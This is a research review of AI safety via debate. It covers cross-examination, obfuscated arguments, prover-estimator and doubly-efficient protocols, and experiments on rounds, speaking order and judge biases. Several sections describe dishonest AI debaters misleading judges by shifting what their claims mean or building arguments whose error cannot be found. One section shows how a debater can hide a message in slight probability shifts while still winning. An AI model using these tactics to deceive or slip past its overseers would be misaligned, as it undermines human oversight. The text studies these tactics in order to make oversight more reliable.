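The digit game that Irving and colleagues tested in 2018 measures the effect of commitment. Two players take turns revealing lit pixels, up to four or six in total. They can't misreport a pixel, but they can choose misleading ones. The judge is a small neural network that the researchers trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

In one version, the liar names a false digit before play starts, and the judge decides which of the two named digits fits the pixels better. In the other, the liar names no digit, the judge can choose any of the ten, and the liar wins if the judge's choice is wrong.

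| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest player wins, no commitment | Honest player wins, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment cut the liar's win rate from 40.3% to 14.8% with four pixels and from 25.6% to 11.1% with six. To allow for the choice being between two digits instead of ten, the programs played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. Commitment helped the honest player because it could choose its pixels against one lie at a time, whereas without commitment the same two or three pixels had to rule out all nine.

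Most of the lies that still succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 4 passed easily for a 9, and a 5 for an 8. The honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be lit, but the rules allowed only lit pixels. Commitment doesn't help if the honest player can't show the evidence against the lie.

The players in this game were search programs that could consult the judge without limit, so they played close to perfectly. The name of a digit also has only one meaning, whereas a debater who commits to a sentence may still be free to decide later what it meant.

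### A claim with two meanings

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happened in debates between people at OpenAI. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short conceptual puzzles that need little calculation. One is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The judge did not understand the physics well enough to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

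The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Its early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. For example, when an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, the opponent asked what varying density meant and added a question of its own.

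The team responded by making each round of a debate narrower than the last. Each debater supports their position with a few short claims and objects to the other's claims. The protocol picks one disputed objection, and the next round is only about that. The judge's ruling on the last dispute decides the whole debate.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the prime numbers in a large range to explain why cross-examination can work. A debater states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent names that half. Repeating this twenty times reduces a range of about a million numbers to a single number, which the judge can check.

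Cross-examination assumes that each claim has a fixed meaning. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about an iceberg that contains air and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, it does displace more water, but the tub doesn't overflow because the escaped air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase.

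Under either reading, one half of the argument is false. But the opponent says it meant only the ice when the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases, and says it meant the ice and the air when the honest debater attacks the conclusion that water spills over. The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably within the 250 characters allowed for an argument. They could not simply penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters also say ambiguous things.

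### Questioning an earlier copy

The solution was to let a debater question a copy of its opponent, taken at the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy hasn't seen anything that came later, so it doesn't know which half of the argument is under attack. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless the questioner quotes an exchange in its argument.

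In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice. If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers "both", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If it refuses to choose, the honest debater can show the judge the refusal.

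Barnes and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the debaters disagree about how many primes there are up to 20. The dishonest debater says nine, one too many. A few steps later it claims there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice, because the lower range also includes it. If the range excludes 5, the only prime is 7. The copy answers that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10, so the claim of two primes is false.

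A copy of the opponent might answer differently each time, so the rules let a debater ask it the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If the copy picks between two meanings at random, asking ten times will produce both 99.8% of the time. If it gives one meaning 90% of the time, asking ten times will produce both about 65% of the time. When both appear, the honest debater can show the judge that the opponent contradicts itself.

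In theory, cross-examination also extends the range of questions that debate can settle. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play and a judge of modest computing power, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The memory limit exists because the judge has to read the state of the computation at the disputed point. If the state is too large to read, a debater can only describe it loosely, and can later change what the description meant. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent about any single detail of the state, which commits the opponent to a complete state without anyone having to write it out. Barnes and colleagues proved that this extends debate to NEXP, a class of questions whose "yes" answers may need exponentially long proofs. Both results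 assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### The trials with people

People can't be copied, so the team proposed two substitutes. With backtracking, a debater who receives an unexpected answer can return to the round in question, have the opponent confirm the answer, and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. With teams, each debater has a partner outside the room. When a debater suspects that the opponent's answer has shifted, the opponent's partner reads only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then guesses who gave which answer, and the challenger's team wins if the guess is correct.

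The team had not tested this second version when it published the rules. A reader pointed out that a blind guess would succeed half the time, so any debater with less than a 50% chance of winning would do better to challenge.

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples, but they don't give win rates. They had stopped running statistical comparisons with baselines and were looking for any trick that let a wrong answer win, so that they could change the rules to block it. This is a reasonable way to improve a protocol quickly, but it doesn't show how much any single rule helped. *Debate update*, the follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, lists cross-examination among several such rules, with the problems they were meant to solve.

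| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater avoids precise answers | Debaters state explicit claims, and each round narrows to one dispute |
| Every claim is true but together they mislead | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| The meaning of a claim shifts | Debaters can question an earlier copy of the opponent |
| The same question keeps coming back | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next dispute |
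| A debater overstates its certainty | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities instead of wins |

The team also worried that training AI systems under these rules might never settle on a stable strategy. A dishonest debater gains if its opponent can't predict its answers, but it has to answer the same way as its own copies. These two aims conflict because the debaters are copies of the same model.

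### The obfuscated argument

Cross-examination catches a debater who contradicts its earlier statements. It doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that both debaters know is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step.

Barnes argued both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that, without friction, the water from both must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this second argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the error. A dishonest debater could have used it without ever contradicting themselves.

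Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. Mathematicians can show that it isn't prime without knowing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. If the dishonest debater splits each range again, the honest debater still can't tell which range contains a factor.

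They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim, F, the dishonest debater chooses a related claim, A, that neither debater can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. It then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. In logic, "if A then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two statements is false, and neither debater knows which.

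The dishonest debater then supports each statement with two more, using new claims B and C that neither debater can settle. This gives four statements, and exactly one of them is false:

| A | The other claim | The false statement |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | If B then A |
| False | B is false | If "if B then A" is true, then A |
| True | C is true | If C then "if A then F" |
| True | C is false | If "if C then (if A then F)" is true, then "if A then F" |

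After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. If the honest debater has to choose a branch at random each time, it reaches the false statement in one of every 1,024 debates on average and loses the rest. A judge with time to check 100 statements at random would find the error 9.8% of the time.

A sound argument of the same length would pass every check. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one hidden error, 100 successful checks should make the judge only about 53% confident that it is sound. Questioning a copy of the dishonest debater doesn't help either, because the copy gives the same answers every time and has no more information about the error than anyone else.

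A judge who refused to believe any long argument would reject some true answers, because they need long arguments too. In one example from Barnes and Christiano, the argument for the right answer had around 30 statements with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement at the points where the argument ended was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often need to be at least 99% certain to side correctly with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

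They doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge, who could learn that failing to find a factor proves very little. They worry more about the arguments they built for their physics questions, because they could build one for every question they were studying and found nothing that reliably distinguished these arguments from honest ones. In the discussion that followed, a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had checked this systematically. So the problem may be less general than it appears, or may depend on the subject.

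Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find an error if the argument were wrong. The argument must either be short or have a conclusion that holds unless many steps are wrong. If an argument had 1,024 statements and at least 100 had to be false before its conclusion failed, a judge who checked 30 at random would find a false one about 95% of the time.

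### Challenging one step of a computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one debater must write out every step, to avoid hidden errors. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing and the judge needs far less. Earlier proofs allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power.

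The protocol treats a task as a computation, a list of instructions in which each step depends on earlier ones. Some steps call for human judgement. For example, a researcher might ask a model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw. People may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so the protocol treats their answer as a probability. One debater, the proponent, claims that the computation leads to "yes", and a challenger disputes this. Either may be the dishonest one.

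1. The proponent states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes", given the steps so far.
2. The debaters draw a random number that neither controls. Each asks an independent copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the step counts as "yes". Otherwise it counts as "no".
4. The challenger either accepts the step, and the debate moves to the next one, or stops the debate and disputes the stated probability.
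5. If the challenger stops, the judge collects many human answers to that step alone. The challenger wins if their average is too far from the stated probability, and the proponent wins if it is close.
6. If the challenger never stops, the result of the last step decides the debate.

In the caffeine example, the proponent might leave out a study and state that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger stops there, human raters examine the study. If close to 75% of them see a flaw, the proponent wins.

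An unjustified challenge loses the debate, so the challenger can't win by disputing everything. If the proponent distorts an important step, the challenger will dispute it, so that doesn't win either. The copies in step 2 have not seen the current debate, so a debater can't choose its number after seeing the other debater's.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, even a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power wins a single debate at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result lowers this rate. For example, a debater that wins 40% of independent debates would win the majority of 101 debates about 2% of the time.

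The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation, provided the result isn't too sensitive to small errors. The proof measures this sensitivity with a number K. If the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K times that amount. Suppose a conclusion fails if any of 1,000 steps goes wrong. Raising each step's chance of failure from zero to 0.1% would raise the conclusion's chance of failure to 63%, so K is close to 1,000. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the method reduces the number of judgements needed only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

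Even when K is 1, the constants printed in the protocol require the judge to detect a difference of one part in 600, which takes about 20 million human answers to a single disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked their theorem with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, and that version uses different constants. The printed ones were probably not meant for practical use. Still, the proof shows only that the number of judgements stays fixed, not that it is small. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites a 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, *Debate is efficient with your time*, as further work on how much human input reliable oversight needs.

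The guarantee also assumes that there is a written argument people could verify step by step, and that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. Human judgement counts as correct by definition, so the protocol will reproduce any mistaken belief that most raters share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds if people are wrong about some of the questions.

The protocol prevents obfuscated arguments because the proponent has to spell out every step in a form the challenger can test. This requirement limits the protocol's use, because a model might know an answer through a short line of reasoning when the version people could check is too long for any model to write out.

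### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims into smaller ones but change who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, states an answer and breaks it into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and the next round splits that subclaim in the same way. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check.

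In the earlier recursive debates, the honest debater had to locate the error in an obfuscated argument. Here it can instead express general doubt, and the prover has to show that the doubt is misplaced.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, of which nine are true and one is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one of them is false, so that the original claim must be false. The prover now has to choose a subclaim and a direction. To simplify, suppose the judge settles that subclaim at once and the prover's reward is the size of the estimator's error, counted as a loss if the prover picked the wrong direction. If the prover says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once:

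0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also gains zero on average. A prover that doesn't know where its error is can't gain by hiding it. If all ten subclaims are true and the estimator gives the same probabilities, the prover says "too low" and gains 0.1 every time.

An estimator could still cheat by spreading small doubts across a sound argument. Suppose the answer depends on ten subclaims all being true, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true but claims there is a 10% chance that one of them is false. This lowers the probability of the whole answer to 90%, but the prover can expose an error of only one percentage point in any subclaim. The protocol therefore increases the rewards in each later round. Here, multiplying them by ten would make the one-point error count as much as the ten-point drop in the answer's probability.

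The multiplier depends on how fragile the argument is. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. The argument with ten essential subclaims has ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies show a drug is effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. An opponent has to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

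Under the main theorem, if a sufficiently stable argument exists and the prover can answer every subclaim in it, an honest prover can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. For any prover, however it splits its claims, some estimator can also limit the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This limit doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing from a fragile argument.

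Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to reject some true answers to keep out false ones. A prover defending a true answer may lose if every argument for it is fragile. They defend this as reasonable when human judgement is imprecise, since people should distrust a conclusion that would change if several uncertain facts were slightly off. A low reward therefore shows only that the prover lacked a robust argument, not that the opposite answer is true.

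The guarantee becomes weaker in practice as the argument gets longer. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256, or about 0.004, so training would have to pick up a small signal. The estimator also needs more computing than the prover, and the extra amount grows with a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The paper treats q as a small fixed number.

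Another theorem covers the result of training. If the prover and estimator reach an equilibrium in which the prover commits to its strategy first, the prover answers correctly on more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions. For 95% accuracy, ε is 1%. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the theorem then requires the stability condition to hold on all but about one question in 25,600, and the prover must be able to answer the subclaims just as reliably. Real questions could easily fail to meet these requirements even if most have good arguments.

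An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition given above. The paper is entirely theoretical and doesn't test whether language models could produce stable arguments or usable probabilities.

### Accurate answers with a hidden message

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that accurate statements can still mislead a judge. It demonstrates this with the 2023 stepwise protocol, in which the proponent states a probability at each step.

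The judge tolerates small errors in these probabilities, which gives the proponent some freedom. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is, but the proponent also wants the judge to believe that the owners neglected maintenance. It can raise each probability slightly to suggest neglect, or lower each one slightly to suggest the opposite. No single step is far enough from the truth for a challenge to succeed, and the proponent still wins as often as an honest one would. But over many steps the shifts form a pattern, and anyone who knows how to look for it can read the proponent's message.

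The paper proves that the amount of information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, until the message is complete. For K = 1, the proof allows a shift of just under 1/2,400 without noticeably affecting the debate. Ignoring constants, the message would take roughly millions of steps to come through clearly. A protocol that tolerated errors of several percentage points would let it through much faster.

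To reduce this, the paper proposes a wider cross-examination in which the challenger can also object that the proponent's errors over the last W steps all lean the same way. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps while a deliberate bias doesn't, so the judge can detect a bias smaller by a factor of the square root of W, or a tenth as large with a window of 100 steps. The theorem states that an unbiased proponent with a true claim would still win at least 60% of the time, and a proponent with a steady bias above the detectable level would win less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the longer window, and a debater could still send its message without leaning in one direction, such as by choosing which true points to raise.

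A debater who defends the true answer doesn't raise the dishonest win rate, but may still leave the judge with a false belief about something that wasn't being debated. No measure based on verdicts would detect that.

### Applying it to language models

Language models suit cross-examination better than people do because developers can copy them exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that developers can also put the question to the same model with the earlier debate messages removed from its context, so they don't need a second copy.

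None of the four works on cross-examination discussed here tested it with language models, so they give no dishonest win rate for it. A dishonest win rate was reported for the digit game, but that game tested commitment without language. The results for debates between language models, such as those by Khan and colleagues, come from protocols in which debaters could attack each other's earlier arguments but couldn't question an earlier copy of their opponent.

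Such a test would probably run into inconsistent answers early, because language models often answer the same question differently even when they aren't trying to deceive anyone. If an honest debater's copy misstated its own meaning 5% of the time, ten questions would produce at least one misstatement in about 40% of cases. Under the 2020 rules, the dishonest debater could show the judge that one answer and hide the other nine. If the judge saw all ten, an occasional slip would look different from a story that changes every time, but the transcript would be longer.

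The comparison would be simple to run on the hidden-story questions from earlier experiments. The same debaters would argue the same questions with and without access to earlier copies, and the researchers would count how often the false answer won in each condition. They would need questions where the dishonest debater relies on shifting definitions, as in the dispute over what "desert" means. If it won mostly because the honest debater failed to find a quotation, questioning an earlier copy would change very little.

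## Rebuttal rounds, speaking order and length limits

A rebuttal round lets a debater answer its opponent's claims, whereas cross-examination makes the opponent explain them. In the harbour story, the dishonest debater claimed that the ship's captain signalled the tower three times and got no reply. If the debate stops there, the accusation goes unanswered. With one more turn, the honest debater can quote the passage in which the harbourmaster falls asleep on the watch he took over from Brandt. The captain did signal, but the passage shows that Brandt was not to blame for the lack of reply.

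### What another turn adds and costs

An extra rebuttal round also gives the dishonest debater another turn to defend its earlier claim or make a new one, and nobody can answer a claim made in the last speech. The longer transcript gives the judge more chances to miss the decisive line.

A false claim usually takes fewer words to make than to refute. Suppose that making a claim takes 15 words, refuting it takes 50, and each debater has 150 words a turn. The dishonest debater can then make ten claims per turn, and the honest debater can refute three. If the dishonest debater makes ten new claims every turn, the number of unanswered claims grows by seven each round. If it can't make new claims after its first turn, the honest debater can refute all ten in four turns. Extra rounds of equal length therefore help the honest side most when the rules limit new claims, or when the judge stops trusting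 a debater after a few refutations.

### Speaking at the same time or in turn

In simultaneous debate, both debaters write each round's speeches without seeing each other's. Khan and colleagues used this format and chose three rounds because that was the fewest that allowed real interaction. A debater can state its case in round one, criticise the opponent's in round two and answer the opponent's criticism in round three. Neither side has the last word, but neither can reply to the other's final speech.

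In a sequential debate, the debaters take turns, so five out of six speeches can answer an opponent, compared with four in a simultaneous debate. However, taking turns gives the two sides unequal positions. The first speaker describes the dispute before the judge has heard anything else, and the last speaker can make a claim that the opponent cannot answer.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used sequential debates about short detective stories. Each side introduced the case, argued that its suspect was guilty, and then rebutted the other side. In the rebuttals, debaters could reinterpret evidence but not add any, which removes one advantage of speaking last. The human judges picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

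Having the last word does not seem to have helped the second speaker, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The honest debater spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so part of the 22-point difference may come from how hard the stories were. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

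In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer has to speak first because the critic needs an answer to assess. The critic's first speech therefore responds to a specific answer, unlike the opening speeches in a simultaneous debate.

### One turn and two turns with human judges

The first experiments on this question found no benefit from arguments or counter-arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right or wrong answer to questions from QuALITY. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

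The 194 judges could open the story for only 90 seconds. They alternated between three conditions, judging each question in only one: the story alone, the story with the excerpts chosen for both answers, and the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the excerpts but no arguments. In a follow-up survey, judges who said they had read the excerpts were more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter said they distrusted the arguments.

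Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments may have failed because the writers produced them independently, so neither side pointed out what was wrong with the other's case. They thought a debate with several turns might do better, and tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten professional writers each read an existing argument and wrote a counter-argument with excerpts. Writers got a larger bonus for persuading a judge to pick a false answer, because a true answer is harder to attack.

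The judges were the 16 best performers from a pilot of 32. They had access to the story and up to five minutes for each judgement. They judged once after the opening material and again after the counter-arguments. For comparison, they judged other questions with the excerpts but no arguments. They could abstain, and the payment rules initially made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues later raised this threshold to 75%.

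| Judges saw | Sure enough to answer | First judgement: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Second judgement: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 60% | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 |
| Excerpts and arguments | 60% | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 |
| Excerpts | 75% | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 |
| Excerpts and arguments | 75% | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 |

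Counter-arguments made no significant difference. At the lower threshold, judges who gave an answer were wrong 21.9% of the time after reading the opening arguments and 22.3% of the time after the counter-arguments. At the higher threshold, the share of right answers rose by about four points between the two judgements, but it rose almost as much when the judges saw no arguments, so the rise probably came from the extra time or the extra excerpts.

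One of the debates shows how a second turn can fail. The question was what an alien ship's main concern is. The true answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and in the false answer, the masters are bounty hunters. The opening argument for the true answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and the counter-argument on that side mostly repeated this. The counter-argument for the false answer made a new point, that the ship was a trap and so its masters meant to capture people, and the debate ended before anyone could answer it.

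Poor writing does not seem to be the explanation. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, which averaged above seven out of ten, and those supporting the true answer scored higher. The study had few judges, so it could have missed a small benefit. A large one is unlikely, since results at the lower threshold were slightly worse with arguments than without them.

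### From one round to six with model judges

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds. GPT-4-Turbo debaters argued 400 QuALITY questions for up to six rounds, using the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. Several models judged the transcripts without seeing the stories.

Judges did best after one or two rounds, and more rounds did not raise accuracy for any of them. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate as the debates got longer, while weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after the second round. Khan and colleagues suggest that weak judges struggle to weigh a longer exchange. At 150 words a speech, a six-round debate can run to 1,800 words.

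They infer that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the rounds go on, but another of their measurements points the other way. When a copy of GPT-4-Turbo rated the debaters' drafts, it found those for the false answer less convincing in each successive round and those for the true answer more convincing. It rated each draft against a placeholder in which the opponent only insists that its own answer is right, so the ratings measure how well a debater built on the earlier rounds, but not how it fared against a real reply in the same round. The honest debater may gain from the earlier exchange but lose that gain when its opponent also replies.

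Khan and colleagues also think better quotations would help more than extra rounds. Their honest debaters often missed the best line in the story or repeated old quotations, and a fourth round only adds words if the debater has no new evidence.

The ablation covers only model judges. Khan and colleagues kept three rounds for human judges, and none of the 16 who answered their survey said they usually decided after the first round. Seven thought more than three rounds would be useful, but nobody tested this.

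### A critic's first message

Elasky and colleagues tested rebuttals in debates where nothing is hidden from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles in which the solver infers, from examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether to agree with the answer and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

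Adding the critic raised macro-F1 substantially over open consultancy for three of five model pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, full debate | Judge checked, critic's opening only |
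|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler judge prompt, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. For the three pairs that benefited, the F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by 4 to 7 points for right answers.

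#### The critic has to be better than the judge

All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. Alone, they solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but they classified answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. Elasky and colleagues first considered whether this gap explained why some pairs benefited and two did not, but it cannot, because the two pairs that did not benefit had the same gap.

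Elasky and colleagues measured how well the critic's agreement or disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well the judge did so after reading only the problem and the proposed answer. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that benefited. Of the other two, it was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and less than one point better in the smaller Qwen pair.

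A judge gains nothing by adopting the verdict of an equally good critic. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after debate came within three points of the critic's, so the critic's ability roughly set the limit on what the debate achieved.

#### The judge has to check the critic

The judge also has to test the critic's objection. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a programming problem that asks for a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the root. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n.

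Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs through the program, found no error and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that would fail, n = 3 and s = 3. That request is impossible because the total must be at least 5, but the program treats it as possible. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the case and rejected the program. It only had to check one small input that it had not thought to try, rather than solve the problem.

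In another problem, the proposer's program was right for every n from 1 upwards but wrong for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks in which it wrote that the program handled n = 0 separately, but the program did not. The judge then dismissed the critic's objection with high confidence, without comparing it with the code.

This judge did its own checking less often when a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, it did so in 82% of those from consultancy and 31% of those from full debates, where it tended to summarise what each side had said instead. A judge that summarises instead of checking can be misled by a confident critic or talked out of a valid objection by a confident proposer.

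The evidence for these two conditions is limited. In each of the five model pairs, the conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show whether one matters more. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, and general ability could account for both conditions. For code, the checking rates come from samples of about 20 transcripts for each combination of verdict and outcome. The critics could also agree with the proposer and were not told to mislead anyone, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object to wrong answers. A judge that ends up close to the critic's verdict would be less safe with a critic that argued for whichever verdict it was assigned.

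An objection can also be correct without settling the question. In pilot debates on mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. The judge had to rule only on the final answer, and exposing a bad step did not show that the answer was wrong.

#### Removing the rebuttals

To measure what the later speeches contributed, Elasky and colleagues gave judges only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening. For the three pairs that benefited, macro-F1 was statistically the same as in the full debate, and verdicts matched on 94% to 99% of the questions. The other two pairs gained nothing in either version, even though their judges checked more often in the full debate.

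A single critique therefore gave almost all the benefit at a lower cost. Elasky and colleagues recommend a shorter sequence for labelling answers, in which one model answers, another criticises once and the judge decides. They limit the finding to models not trained on debate, since training might teach debaters to use the later rounds better.

According to Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper on training, Gould and colleagues (2026) approximated debater training by picking the best of several drafts. Adding critic rounds improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through debates against copies of itself added little. Like the results of Elasky and colleagues, this suggests that most of the gain comes from having a critic at all.

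### Judges who favour longer speeches

If judges prefer longer arguments, a debater can win by writing more. Khan and colleagues noticed this when they had debaters revise their drafts in response to criticism. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the team could not tell whether the arguments themselves were better.

Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament on 291 questions between versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words. Debaters with longer targets earned higher Elo ratings from a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The researchers interpreted this as a bias towards length, but longer speeches also have room for more quotations, so some of the advantage may have been deserved.

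Their remedy is a strict word limit. Asking for a length alone does not work well, because Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. The software therefore asks for 100 words, generates three candidates for every draft it needs, and discards any with fewer than 70 or more than 150. If too few remain, it truncates the overlong ones and marks the cut.

A length limit stops one side from outwriting the other, but it can hurt the honest debater, who usually needs more words to correct a claim than the opponent needed to make it. Evidence suggests that the exact limit matters less to human judges. Khan and colleagues tested speeches of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words with human judges, and accuracy stayed within the 86% to 92% range of their other experiments. Of the judges surveyed, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference. Limits become more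 important when debaters are trained to win, because they can then learn to exploit a judge's preference for longer arguments.

### Judges who favour a position

Many model judges also favour an answer because of its position, so Khan and colleagues had them judge each debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The bias was largest for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A version of GPT-4 without chat training always predicted A. Human judges showed little of this bias when they had a debate to read, but more when they answered without one.

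Judging each debate in both answer orders and averaging the results corrects the measured accuracy for a judge's bias toward one position. Suppose a judge decides 60% of debates correctly on their merits and picks the first answer in the rest. It scores 100% if the true answer always comes first and 60% if it always comes second. The average is 80%, the accuracy expected if the order were random.

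Averaging the results from both speaking orders does not improve the judge, because the dishonest debater still wins 20% of the time. Swapping the order can offer some protection if developers send every debate in which the verdict changes to another judge. In this example, those debates would include all the wrong verdicts. The judge's confidence is a less reliable warning sign, because GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% sure in a quarter of the cases where its verdict changed with the order.

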